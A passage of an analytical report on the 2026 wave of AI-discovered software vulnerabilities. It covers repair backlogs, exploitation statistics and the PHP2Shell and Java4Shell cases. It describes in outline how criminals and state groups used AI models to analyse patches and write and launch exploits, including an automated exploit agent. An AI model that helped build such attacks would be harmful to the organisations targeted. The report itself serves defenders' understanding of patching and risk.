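The last part of the model uses the mathematics of epidemics to describe break-ins that spread from one system to the next. A disease dies out if patients recover faster than they infect others, and a break-in likewise stays small if staff contain it faster than it spreads. Unfixed flaws make neighbouring systems easier to break into, so a growing backlog can cause break-ins to spread faster than staff contain them, even if nobody has changed how the organisation's systems are connected.

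### Repairing faster or dividing the network

Faghani then simulated 260 connected systems over 70 time steps, with discovery at one to ten times its normal speed. He tried three kinds of network: one with random connections, one with many short paths, and one in which a few hubs have most of the connections. Backlogs and break-ins increased with the speed of discovery, and random networks did best.

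Faghani compared doubling repair capacity with segmentation in the network with hubs, with discovery at eight times the normal rate. Segmentation divides a network so that someone who breaks into one part can't easily reach the others. Faghani simulated it by weakening every connection by 60%. The table gives averages over 32 runs.

| Result | Capacity doubled | Segmentation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
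| Unfixed flaws per system | 0.330 | 0.883 | 0.343 |
| Risk (compromise weighted by each system's importance) | 0.657 | 0.828 | 0.623 |
| Size of the spreading break-in | 0.587 | 0.790 | 0.548 |
| Time steps until 20% compromise | 2.41 | 1.75 | 2.38 |

Without either defence, the size of the spreading break-in was 0.838. Doubling repair capacity cut that by 30%, while segmentation cut it by only 6%. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's abstract, which states that segmentation can work better than faster repair in networks with hubs. Faghani reran this comparison after changing the model, so the abstract's claim may be left over from an earlier version of the simulation.

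The formulas suggest why faster repair came out ahead. With the backlogs in the table, a system is roughly 38% susceptible to an attack from a compromised neighbour under segmentation alone, and 17% with doubled repair capacity. Segmentation also weakens the connection between neighbours by 60%, which reduces the 38% to an effective 15%. The two defences slow the spread about equally, but faster repair also prevents direct break-ins, which segmentation does not.

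The comparison could go the other way in a real organisation. Every simulated organisation in the table reached 20% compromise within the first three of 70 steps, which left segmentation little to protect. By contrast, a hospital with two systems facing the internet and 300 behind them could protect most of the 300 by dividing its network. Many organisations could also tighten their internal firewalls sooner than they could double their repair staff.

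None of the model's parameters come from measurements of a real organisation. Faghani calls the study synthetic and wants readers to treat the results as qualitative. The simulation is also harsher than the theory behind it, because the epidemic threshold assumes that staff eventually contain a break-in and the simulation's update rule leaves containment out. A system's chance of being compromised can therefore only rise. The results are useful for showing which assumptions matter, but not for estimating how likely a break-in is. An organisation could replace some of the assumptions with its own records, such as how many repairs it completes in a month.

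### Whether old flaws run out

In the example, the surge stops after six months without a stated reason. Dontje expects the real surge of 2026 to end because there is only so much old code. AI is working through flaws that built up over decades, and once people have fixed those, the numbers should level off and decline.

The format-string flaw, a mistake in which a program treats untrusted text as formatting instructions, is a precedent for the rise in AI-found flaws. Talos researchers cited by Hinton (2026) in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* note that this class of flaw emerged in 2000 and that discoveries climbed until 2005, then declined. They also note that AI has so far found only known types of flaw. Even if AI-found flaws took only as long to peak, the peak would come in about 2031. The comparison is also imperfect because format-string flaws are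 a single kind of mistake, whereas AI finds many kinds.

Faghani's equation for the pool shows what a finite stock would mean. In a hypothetical program with 3,000 undiscovered flaws, programmers add 30 a month and people find 1% of the pool a month, also 30, so the pool stays the same size. AI then raises the discovery rate to 4% or 10% a month.

| Time since the change | Found per month at 4% | Found per month at 10% |
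|---|---|---|
| Start | 120 | 300 |
| 1 year | 86 | 111 |
| 2 years | 64 | 54 |
| 3 years | 51 | 37 |
| 5 years | 38 | 31 |

Both columns fall back towards 30, because in the long run people can't find more flaws than programmers add, but the surge takes years to fade. At the 4% rate, a team that fixes 40 flaws a month would fall further behind for about four and a half years, and its backlog would peak at roughly 1,450. At 10%, it would start to catch up sooner, after less than three years, but from a larger backlog of about 2,270.

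Twenty years ago, researchers were already arguing about whether searching for flaws depletes the stock of them. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2005), Rescorla doubted that it did. He grouped the flaws in a public vulnerability database by program and by the year they first appeared, then checked whether discoveries slowed as software aged. He mostly found no clear decline. Even the estimate most favourable to depletion implied that half the flaws would still be undiscovered after about two and a half years, and the data were also consistent with no decline at all.

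This led him to question disclosure itself. Let p be the chance that criminals would find a secret flaw independently, C(private) the cost of attacks while only they know about it, and C(public) the cost of attacks after everyone does. Disclosing the flaw reduces the expected cost of attacks only if

p × (C(private) + C(public)) > C(public)

If p is 10%, secret attacks would have to cost more than nine times as much as public ones for disclosure to be worthwhile. If the supply of flaws is practically unlimited, p is close to zero and disclosure looks like a mistake. But Rescorla assumed that researchers find flaws in random order, and the many duplicate reports of 2026 suggest that people with similar tools find the same ones. That raises p and strengthens the case for disclosure. He also noted that faster patching would help by lowering C(public).

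Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, answered Rescorla in 2006 with better data on one system. They objected that his database often didn't show when a flaw had entered the code, so they traced each flaw in the OpenBSD operating system back through its source. Of 140 flaws reported over seven and a half years, 87 were already in the code when the study period began. People reported 58 of these old flaws in the first half of the period and only 28 in the second. On their best-fitting model, the rate of reports of old flaws fell from one every 20 days to one every 42, and about 68% of the old flaws had been found by the end. Ozment had estimated a faster decline from a smaller data set the year before, and he later told readers to use the slower estimate.

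So the old flaws were running out, but slowly. Finding half of them took at least 2.6 years, and OpenBSD was a favourable case because Ozment and Schechter had chosen it for its developers' attention to security. They also couldn't measure how hard people were looking for flaws, and reports would have fallen in the same way if skilled researchers had lost interest in OpenBSD.

*Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, a longer study by Shi, Zou and colleagues, followed OpenBSD for 22 years and the Firefox browser for nine. The number of remaining flaws was falling in both, although newer code wasn't necessarily more secure than older code. The study counted 1,630 Firefox vulnerabilities between 2011 and 2020, or about 180 a year. In 2026 Mozilla fixed 271 bugs for a single release after adding AI to its search for flaws. The two counts may not cover exactly the same things,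 but Firefox clearly still contained many flaws that the older methods had missed.

This suggests that both sides could be right. Searching uses up the flaws that a given method can find, as Ozment and Schechter observed, but a better method then finds flaws that the earlier one missed. An estimate that 68% of the flaws are gone therefore holds only for the methods in use at the time.

### New code, stronger models and unsearched products

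Programmers also keep adding new flaws. Version 7.4 of the Linux kernel took in a record 19,671 changes, according to Slashdot's *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge Window the Largest in Kernel History* (2026). Many of those changes are repairs, and AI isn't the only reason for the record. People may also want their work in 7.4 because they expect it to get long-term support, Rudra reports in *Linux 7.4’s Merge Window is Huge* (2026). But any change can introduce a flaw. Dana, in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, quotes a study of open-source projects that found no evidence that developers introduce significantly fewer flaws over time.

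AI could change that by checking code before release, as the Talos researchers expect. In March the kernel developer Willy Tarreau guessed that people were reporting bugs faster than they were writing them and might be clearing a long backlog. rgmoore (2026), in *Significant raise of reports*, replied that this would work only if projects checked new code as thoroughly as old code before accepting it, instead of using AI to produce as much new code as possible. If such checks cut the 30 monthly reports in the first example to 10 after the surge, the team would clear its 480 old flaws in 16 months instead of 48.

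However, stronger models can find old flaws that earlier ones missed. Cisco Talos' *The time of much patching is coming* describes AI as getting better at finding bugs with each new version. The curl project's experience fits this. In September, Anthropic's newer scanner found a much worse flaw than the Mythos Preview scan had found in May, though the May results could easily have suggested that curl was nearly clean. The same old code can therefore produce a new surge of reports after each big improvement in the tools.

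There are also many products that nobody has searched properly. Anthropic had reported flaws in hundreds of open-source projects by early November, but npm alone contains hundreds of thousands of packages. Most of those packages matter to very few people, but researchers won't search all the important ones in the same year. Firmware has been searched even less thoroughly. If researchers reach different kinds of product at different times, the total number of reports may stay high even as the surge in reports for each product fades as expected.

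### Signs of a peak in November 2026

In August, Linus Torvalds called oversized Linux test releases a "new normal", according to TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says 'huge' Linux kernel updates are now the status quo*. By 8 November he was more hopeful. Alexei Starovoitov, who maintains BPF, the part of the kernel that runs small programs in a protected space, had told him that fixes there were now arriving faster than new reports. Torvalds wrote that this "sounds lovely if true". Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Says AI-Assisted Linux Kernel Fixes Are Becoming the Norm* (2026) also reports his caution that most other areas probably hadn't got that far, though that might be starting to change.

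If Starovoitov is right, BPF now meets the condition for a shrinking backlog, at least partly because AI helped write fixes as well as reports. This is encouraging evidence that repair capacity can catch up with discovery, but it comes from one part of one unusually well-staffed project and lacks published figures.

Not all kernel reviewers felt the relief. In the same week Lorenzo Stoakes, an engineer at the chip designer Arm, said he would stop reviewing most code outside the areas he maintains because of the volume of AI-generated changes. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026) quotes him as saying such changes had grown to about half of what he reviews. When kernel developers work through their backlog faster, they also shift some of it to the organisations that run Linux, which then have more fixes to install.

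The number of new flaws in Microsoft's monthly release also fell, from around 1,400 in October to about 1,090 in November, according to *The November 2026 Security Update Review* (Childs, 2026). That is a drop of more than a fifth, but over only one month, and the November release was still about ten times the size of a typical one a year earlier. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) puts the company's total for the year so far at more than 5,100.

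Counts like these are also a poor way to spot a peak, because they measure released fixes rather than flaws awaiting repair. An outside observer of the team in the first example would see 30 fixes a month before the surge, then 40 a month during it and for another four years, with no sign of when the surge had ended. A fall in the number of confirmed flaws awaiting repair, and in how long they had waited, would be a better sign. Few projects publish those figures. Anthropic's dashboard comes closest, and in early November its gap between reported flaws and known fixes was still growing.

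## How often and how quickly new flaws are attacked

The fifth premise is that attackers exploit flaws before they are repaired, and do so widely enough to cause break-ins across many sectors at once. This would require them to exploit a good share of the new flaws, or at least the worst of them. In 2026 the number of flaws under attack rose much more slowly than the number of known flaws, but all of the increase that Google recorded was in flaws it considers high-risk.

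### How attacks come to light

Much of the evidence comes from sensors. The security company CrowdSec gives away software that compares incoming traffic with rules, each describing a known kind of attack. When a rule matches, the software reports the time and the sender's internet address. CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) draws on servers in 190 countries, but these servers detect only attacks that arrive over the internet. They would miss an attack that exploits a flaw in an image editor, or one that gives intruders more control over a Windows machine they have already entered. Other evidence comes from decoy machines and from investigators whom victims call in after a break-in.

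No single observer sees a large share of the flaws that are attacked. VulnCheck added 495 flaws to its list of exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, but its decoys recorded attacks on only 61 of them. The first reports of the 495 came from 79 sources, and CISA was first for 19. Patchstack and Wordfence, which protect websites built with WordPress, were first for 90. VulnCheck links much of its list's growth since 2024 to such firms issuing many more CVE numbers for WordPress add-ons. Some of the growth in exploited flaws may therefore come from better record-keeping, as it does for CVEs in general.

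Evidence of attacks can also emerge late. CrowdSec's records show attacks from five addresses on one 2025 flaw 42 days before researchers published their findings about it. Google Threat Intelligence Group warns that its counts may change as people discover past incidents. A flaw that became public in August and is first attacked in December counts as unexploited in September's statistics, so those statistics understate how many recent flaws will eventually be attacked.

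### More flaws, a smaller share attacked

Rosendahl reports that by the end of September 2026, the number of new CVEs was 105% higher than a year earlier, while CISA's list of exploited flaws had grown by 37%. The list had grown by 30% the year before, when far fewer people were searching for flaws with AI. If both 2026 figures refer to new entries, the chance that a given flaw ends up on the list fell by about a third.

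Microsoft's September release shows a similar pattern. Kapko (2026), in *Microsoft discloses two actively exploited zero-days among 974 vulnerabilities*, reported that the record number of flaws had not led to a surge in attacks. Six weeks later, Dontje counted three exploited flaws among 975. Attacks on the third may have come to light after the release. More than 99% of the flaws still had no known attacks.

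VulnCheck counted 495 newly exploited flaws, 10% more than in the previous six months, while new CVEs rose by 45%. The ratio of newly exploited flaws to new CVEs fell to 1.4%, from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. Attackers had used 14 (1.3%) of the 1,061 flaws that VulnCheck attributed to AI. Garrity (2026) concludes in *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026* that AI-found flaws are no more likely to be attacked than others.

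The 1.4% includes attacks on old flaws, which makes that comparison less reassuring. Only about 190 of the 495 flaws were attacked within a month of publication. VulnCheck's ratio implies roughly 35,000 new CVEs in the half-year, so about 0.5% of new flaws were attacked in their first month. Many AI-found flaws were also new, so attackers may have used them more often than other flaws of the same age. Fourteen cases are too few to settle this, and some of the 1,061 flaws may have been public for longer.

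Attackers do exploit flaws found by AI when the flaws are useful enough. An AI agent from the company Hacktron found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-support software that let outsiders run commands without logging in. Greig reports that one group of attackers was using it within four days of disclosure, and five more within seven. The attackers stole data and installed programs that mine cryptocurrency.

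### Why Google's figures are more worrying

Google recorded 141 exploited flaws from January to August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Woollacott puts the monthly average at 18, up from 10.5. Zero-days rose less, from an average of 8 a month to 11. Much of that rise came from August, when there were 22. The other seven months averaged between 9 and 10.

Markovic reports that about one in 431 of the year's disclosed flaws had come under attack. But the number of exploited flaws that Google rates high-risk rose from 28 in all of 2025 to 75 in eight months of 2026, a fourfold increase in the monthly rate. Subtracting these from the totals leaves 99 other exploited flaws in 2025 and 66 in 2026, or just over eight a month in both years, so all the growth was in high-risk flaws. Google may rate some flaws as high-risk partly because attackers are using them, which would exaggerate this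 pattern.

The one-in-431 figure is also a poor guide to the worst flaws. If the number of high-risk disclosures each month stayed between January's 131 and August's 350, there were between about 1,000 and 2,800 in total, and attackers used roughly 3% to 7% of them. That is more than ten times the rate for flaws in general. If the number of minor flaws doubled, the overall rate would fall even though nobody would be safer.

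Rapid7's figures are less alarming. *Rapid7 warns of three-day gap before attacks exploit flaws* (Sugue, 2026) reports that the company tracked 43 newly exploited flaws of high or critical severity in the third quarter. That was 19% more than a year earlier but 7% fewer than in the second quarter, even though the number of new CVEs had grown much larger in between. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes Rapid7's Christiaan Beek as saying that an explosion in actual exploitation "hasn't materialized".

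Exploitation was also rising fast before the AI models of 2026. Rapid7's *Decoding the Accelerated Cyber Attack Cycle* (2026) counts 146 newly disclosed high or critical flaws that attackers used in 2025, up from 71 in 2024. That 105% increase is much steeper than the 19% for the latest quarter, so AI-assisted discovery should not be credited with all the growth since.

| Data | Periods compared | Change in newly exploited flaws |
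|---|---|---|
| CISA's list, as counted by Rosendahl | 2026 to the end of September, against a year earlier | +37% |
| VulnCheck's list | First half of 2026, against second half of 2025 | +10% |
| Google's records | Monthly average for January to August 2026, against 2025 | +67% |
| Rapid7's records, high and critical flaws only | Third quarter of 2026, against third quarter of 2025 | +19% |

All four counts rose, but they measure different things. VulnCheck's increase covers six months, not a year, and a third of the flaws it listed in that period were in website publishing systems such as WordPress. CISA lists only flaws with a clear remedy. Google's list is much shorter than VulnCheck's, so a few dozen additional flaws raise its total by a larger percentage. Security and network-edge appliances account for 14% of the exploited flaws Google counted, about half the share of networking gear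 in Talos's count. Together, the counts suggest that attackers used more flaws in 2026 than in 2025, but the size of the increase depends heavily on which count is used.

### Three days or eighty

Estimates of how quickly attacks begin differ even more. VulnCheck's median time from a CVE's publication to the first evidence of an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026, while Rapid7 reports an average of three days for the third quarter. VulnCheck's breakdown shows why both figures can be right.

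| First evidence of attack | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1 to 31 days after | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32 to 365 days after | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| More than a year after | 320 (36%) | 148 (30%) |

VulnCheck includes flaws that had been public for years before anyone saw an attack on them. Without the 148 that were more than a year old, its median for 2026 would be less than a month instead of 80 days. Rapid7 describes attacks on serious, recently disclosed flaws, so the time it reports is much shorter.

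The fall from 120 to 80 days is also weaker evidence of faster attacks than it seems. The share of flaws attacked within a month of publication hardly changed, at 38% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. The median fell because flaws more than a year old made up less of the list. The second row shows a more worrying change, with 80 flaws first known to be attacked between 1 and 31 days after publication in all of 2025, and nearly as many in just six months of 2026. Those are often the weeks just after a fix comes out, when many organisations are still testing it.

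Rapid7's three-day "average" also needs careful reading, because it is probably a median. Sugue reports that 71% of the exploitation it tracked began within 7 days of disclosure, 80% within 14 and 90% within 30. With that spread, the 10% of cases that took more than 30 days would alone add at least three days to an ordinary average, and the other slow cases would bring it above five. Rapid7's figure could still be an ordinary average if it includes attacks that began before disclosure or covers a different set of flaws.

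How much attacks appear to have sped up depends heavily on which average is used. In Rapid7's data for 2025, the median time from a flaw's publication to its inclusion on CISA's list fell by three and a half days, from 8.5 to 5.0, while the mean fell by about a month, from 61.0 days to 28.5. Both averages measure the time until CISA lists a flaw, which may be some time after criminals started to use it.

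CrowdSec's sensor data are fairly close to Rapid7's. Of 332 exploited flaws that CrowdSec tracked from late 2024 to mid-2026, 36% came under attack within a day of publication and another 27% within the week. The disagreement between sources matters less for an organisation that takes 43 days to install a fix, the median in Verizon's data, because even on VulnCheck's figures well over a third of exploited flaws are under attack within that time.

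### From a published fix to a working attack

A published fix shows where the flaw is, but the attacker still has to work out how to reach it from outside, what input triggers it and whether triggering it gives them anything useful. The attack then has to work on real systems, which may have different settings from the attacker's test machine. These steps used to take a specialist's time, but an AI model can attempt them with the same cycle of guessing and testing that it uses to find flaws.

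Most of the growth in exploitation came from flaws that already had a fix. Excluding zero-days, Google's monthly average rose from about 3 exploited flaws in 2025 to about 7 in 2026. Google's researchers suggest that attackers may find it easier to have AI study patches, announcements and published demonstration code than to look for new zero-days. Attackers also have more demonstration code to work from. Mitchell (2026), in *Rapid7 says exploits are emerging faster than patches*, reports that the amount available publicly rose by 76% in the year to the second quarter.

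In November, Google reported that researchers had found an exposed server running a system called exploit_agent (Markovic, 2026, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*). The system compared versions of popular web applications from before and after a fix, looked for the flaw, wrote an exploit and launched it. Google said this was the first time it had seen attackers automate discovery and exploitation with no human involved.

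The server also held data stolen from victims, so its operator was a working criminal or spy. But it also contained ordinary tools for guessing passwords and controlling hacked websites, and the public account doesn't include how many victims the AI system compromised. A note on the server described the AI system as a pilot. The operator seems to have preferred French media, entertainment and education sites, which fits Rapid7's finding that people still chose the target and objective in every documented case.

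Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a case from May in which criminals had planned to use a zero-day against many users of a popular open-source tool for administering computers through a web page. Their exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check after a password. Google had "high confidence" that an AI model had helped find the flaw and write the exploit. The script contained long tutorial-like comments, a tidy textbook layout and an invented severity score.

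These clues are good evidence that AI wrote the script, but weaker evidence that it found the flaw, because a person could have found it and asked a model to write the code. The type of flaw is some further evidence that AI found it, because a programmer had written in an exception that contradicted the rest of the login check, and models spot this sort of logic error more easily than older scanners do. Google reported the flaw to the tool's makers, who fixed it, and thinks this may have prevented the attack. SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that the criminals' mistakes had probably interfered with the exploit anyway.

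Government hackers also seem to use AI on known flaws. Google saw APT45, a North Korean group, send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse CVEs and check demonstration exploits. Google judged that the group could not practically have built its collection of exploits without AI. The collection lets the group quickly choose a working exploit when it finds a target running an old version of some software, though having exploits is not the same as carrying out attacks.

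### What holds attackers back

Of the 43 flaws in Rapid7's third-quarter count, 34 could be exploited without a login or any action by a user. The criminals in the May case would have needed each victim's password to use their exploit. Attackers with a password often don't need an exploit. In 2025, 43.9% of the incidents in Rapid7's data began with a valid account that lacked a second login check, while 24.6% began with a software flaw. If break-ins through flaws doubled and everything else stayed the same, total incidents would rise by only about a quarter.

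Attackers also want exploits that work every time, since a failed attempt can crash the target or alert its owner. Rapid7 found that exploitation in 2025 was concentrated in a few kinds of flaw that attackers can exploit dependably, such as ways around a login and mistakes in how programs rebuild stored data. Some very common kinds of website flaw were exploited much less. AI has not removed this limit yet. Google complains of many AI-written exploits that don't work, and says that current automated attack tools are fast but leave obvious traces. But a criminal who can easily try a million websites may be satisfied with a tool that fails on 95 out of 100.

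The FBI issued an alert in November about ARTEX, an AI program meant for authorised security tests. Attackers had used it since at least August against organisations in finance, healthcare, energy and other sectors.

Attackers also have little reason to pay for a new exploit while an old one still works on enough targets. CrowdSec's list of the 50 flaws that attackers use most includes some from 2002, 2012 and 2013, and 19 from 2021 and 2022. Attackers can also buy access to a large company instead of developing an exploit themselves. Rapid7 found hundreds of offers of access on two criminal forums in six months, at an average starting price of $113,275 for victims that supposedly had billions in revenue.

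CrowdSec thinks attackers used to reserve AI models for valuable targets because the models were expensive to run, but that this limit is disappearing now that criminals can run models on their own computers. If this continues, attackers could target small clinics and town councils individually, as they once did only with rich companies.

Staff may then become the tighter limit. Suppose a ransomware gang has enough people to steal data from five companies a month, lock their systems and negotiate with them. If a new exploit gives the gang access to a hundred companies, it can still attack only five a month, and many of the others will have installed the fix before the gang gets to them. The gang can sell the access it can't use, though, and some crimes, such as mining cryptocurrency on hacked servers, need hardly any staff because they involve no negotiation. AI could also take over more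 of the work that follows a break-in, but Rapid7 says attackers have been slower to adopt AI agents than the technology would allow.

### What the counts can't show yet

A list of exploited flaws gives the same weight to a flaw that attackers tried once and one that they tried everywhere. React2Shell, a flaw in software for building websites, is one entry, but CrowdSec saw 444,948 internet addresses looking for it between December 2025 and September 2026. Only 887 of them appeared in the first four days, and the busiest day came eight days after publication. These figures don't measure the number of attackers or victims, because one person can use thousands of addresses and an attempt may fail. Still, attacks could become far more widespread without any flaws being added to the list. They could also become less widespread while the list grows, if attackers try many flaws on a few targets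 each.

The best data also stop too early to rule out a large increase in attacks on the autumn's flaws. VulnCheck's report covers the months to June, and about two thirds of the CVEs published between January and November came out after that. Google's September analysis ends in August, before the two busiest months of the year. Google's figure of 22 zero-days for August could be an early sign of an increase, or August may simply have been an unusual month.

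It is even harder to tell how much of the exploitation involves AI. Only 8% of the threat reports Rapid7 tracked described AI as part of an operation, but investigators can report AI use only if the attackers leave a trace of it. In the May case, much of the evidence was in comments and formatting that the criminals could have removed in a few minutes.

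## Whether break-ins strike many sectors at once: the PHP and Java flaws and earlier cases

The last part of premise 5 is that attackers use new flaws widely enough for break-ins to strike many sectors at once. The PHP flaws of October 2026 were a nearly ideal test of this. Researchers working with AI had found a way to take over servers through software behind roughly 70% of the world's websites. News of it leaked before the fix was released, and attackers made millions of attempts within a day of the fix's release. Yet by the end of that month, security companies had publicly confirmed only a few dozen successful break-ins. By contrast, the WannaCry attack of 2017 and the MOVEit thefts of 2023 each hit hundreds or thousands of organisations within days.

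### PHP2Shell: an old suspicion becomes an emergency

The two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell (CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619), were in the parts of the web language PHP that manage memory and handle errors. Nearly every request to a PHP website uses those parts, and an attacker needed no password to exploit the flaws.

The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) says a developer first noticed the memory problem in 2024 while repairing something else. Nobody knew at the time how to exploit it. Every proposed fix had a serious drawback, such as breaking existing programs or requiring changes to many extensions. The security team needed consensus and couldn't reach it, so work stalled and restarted for months. The foundation calls this delay a structural failure.

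AI-assisted audits showed how dangerous the problem was. The security firm Calif began examining PHP on 30 July 2026 as part of an OpenAI programme, and on 11 August it reported a way to run code on a server. OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day, and the security company Wiz reported another way to attack the flaw 13 days later. This is a striking case of rediscovery, though Calif and OpenAI may have been using similar tools. The foundation had arranged a scan with Anthropic's Claude Mythos earlier in the year, but it credits the later reports with revealing the full danger.

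The fix was ready 71 days after Calif's report, within the customary 90 days. But on 20 October, two days before the planned release, the two CVE numbers began to circulate online. EconoTimes' *PHP’s Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026) reports that the PHP team brought the release forward to 13:40 UTC the next day, less than 23 hours after the leak. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes administrators spending that day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fix, and how to tell whether it had been installed.

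Attackers had started before the fix was released. Amazon recorded an attempt on 17 October, four days before the fix and three days before the CVE numbers spread. Somebody had either heard about the flaws early or found them independently. The security firm OffSeq reports in *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) that its decoy servers received their first suspicious request about 16 hours before the release. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, counted thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours after it, and millions by the next day.

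Many organisations restricted their own services as a precaution. Hundreds of websites went offline on 21 October, according to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026). Banks and airlines in Japan suspended services, and *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) lists the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation among those that temporarily limited access to their sites. Several sectors therefore lost services at the same time because of one shared flaw, but the interruption came from their own precautions.

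### What attackers achieved with the PHP flaws

On 22 October, officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan said they had seen no successful attacks. Thomas Caspers, vice-president of Germany's cyber agency, said the flaws seemed "a little bit more complicated than expected to exploit", and that his agency had prepared for much faster attackers. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that a researcher at the security startup Tolmo had built a working exploit in less than a day. Evidently, a skilled person could attack a test server quickly, but attacking other people's servers was harder.

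In *I want my Wednesday back*, the developer Lucas Luitjes (2026) examined the best public demonstration he could find. He explained that it had to reach the same one of a server's many worker processes several times in a row, which is difficult on a busy site because other visitors' requests get in the way. The attacker also had to know exactly which build of PHP the server ran. Luitjes estimated that trying 50 common builds with every plausible number of workers would take about 50,000 attempts. At ten seconds each, that is nearly six days of conspicuous traffic against one website, before counting repeats. He warned that he was not an exploit developer and expected people to find shortcuts, but his account fits what happened over the following week.

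The first good evidence that attacks had succeeded came on 24 October, when Adel Karimi, a researcher at the AI company Perplexity, reported that attackers had taken control of several decoy servers. These decoys used a single worker process, according to The Hacker News' *CISA Confirms Active Exploitation of Two PHP2Shell Flaws Enabling Remote Code Execution* (2026), so the attackers did not face the main obstacle Luitjes described. Real attackers therefore had working exploits, but the decoys give little indication of how well those exploits would work against a busy shop or newspaper.

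On 26 October CISA added both flaws to its list of exploited vulnerabilities, which also counts failed attempts, and gave federal agencies three days to act. *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts* (Greig, 2026) reports that two security companies, Sophos and Palo Alto Networks, had meanwhile announced successful attacks and then withdrawn the claims. In Palo Alto's case, somebody had attacked a European government agency through a PHP program, but the company could not confirm that the intruder had used these two flaws, according to *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026). Attacks are hard to attribute when most of the web has the same flaw, because almost any break-in at a website will look like a result of it.

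The most serious confirmed attack was on firewalls. On 25 October the Israeli security company Dream found files left by a suspected Chinese group that had taken over 25 servers in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. The group had written its own exploit for one maker's firewall software, which contains PHP. The exploit gave only partial control, so the group combined it with Fragnesia, the Linux flaw public since May. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) describes how the attackers narrowed their targets.

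| Step | Firewalls |
|---|---|
| Management page reachable from the internet | about 19,000 |
| Answered a scan with their software version | about 5,000 |
| In the four chosen countries and running the right version | 240 |
| Taken over | 25 |

The exploit worked on 25 firewalls, about one in ten of those the group chose and one in 760 of the 19,000 it started with. The number fell mostly because the attackers were selective and the exploit worked only on particular versions. Dream's *Chained PHP2Shell Exploit Roots 25 Servers, including US Government Servers* (2026) reports that they then concentrated on three servers in an environment linked to the US government and stole login details there. Arghire's *China-Linked Hackers Exploit PHP2Shell to Root Firewalls* (2026) gives two servers. Spies who want a few valuable networks have little reason to attract attention by breaking into thousands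 of others.

Dream also found AI tools on the attackers' infrastructure, including Anthropic's Claude Code and a scanning program set up to use Chinese models. The style of nearly 40 scripts suggested that AI had helped write them. This is reasonable evidence that AI helped the group, but it doesn't show how long the group would have needed without it. The firewalls were made by Palo Alto Networks and seem to have been running outdated software (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers*).

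Quick patching can't be the main reason that websites escaped. By 27 October, the scanning company Censys counted more than 10 million patched PHP services out of 42 million facing the internet. That is about a quarter in six days, fast compared with Verizon's median of 43 days, but it left tens of millions unpatched. Some of these had other protection, such as a filter that blocks suspicious requests. Arghire (2026) reported on 30 October, in *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress*, that no WordPress site had been compromised, although more than 22.6 million systems were still potentially affected. By then, the monitoring firm GreyNoise had seen at least six successful attacks, Greig (2026) reported in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*.

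Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, concluded at the end of October that the world had largely averted a wave of website hacks. But on 19 November PHP fixed seven more critical flaws, one of which came from an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). Four days later, Arghire (2026), in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell’s Attack Path*, described another flaw that reopened a similar line of attack. Administrators who had rushed to patch in October had to patch again, and some were probably less willing the second time.

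On 3 December Irei was still asking whether PHP2Shell had been a real emergency or mass hysteria. The small number of break-ins doesn't settle this, because on 21 October nobody could know how hard the attack would be to carry out. A bank that took its website down for a day accepted a small disruption to avoid a break-in that might have done much more harm. A stronger criticism of the advice is that it treated every site alike. According to Luitjes's analysis, small, quiet sites with standard settings were in more danger than the large ones that made headlines by going offline.

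### Java4Shell

Four weeks after the PHP release, Calif published another flaw in software that many organisations share. Java4Shell (CVE-2026-114938) is in OpenJDK, the free version of the software that runs Java programs. Calif's Quang Luong found it in about an hour with OpenAI's coding tool Codex, and needed two more hours for the first working exploit. *CISA warns of ‘Java4Shell,’ an AI-found Java bug* (Greig, 2026) reports that the whole job cost less than $200 in computing.

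This time nothing leaked. Oracle, which maintains Java, released its fix on 17 November, the day Calif made the flaw public, and CISA urged immediate patching that evening. Oracle also released an update covering 652 flaws that day, so administrators had to pick the Java fix out of a long list. Calif rated the flaw's severity at 9.2 out of 10 and Oracle at 8.1.

Calif says that Java runs at 90% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies, but that figure greatly overstates how many servers an attacker could take over. The flaw is in a fast routine for decoding Base64, a common way to write files and login tokens as plain text. Java uses this routine only on processors with a particular set of instructions. The Hacker News' *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Java4Shell Flaw* (2026) reproduces the conditions that the makers of Keycloak, an open-source login system, listed for their own product.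 These include an unpatched version of OpenJDK from 17.0.6 onward, a processor that offers those instructions to Java, and the fast routine being switched on. The program must also pass untrusted data to the decoder.

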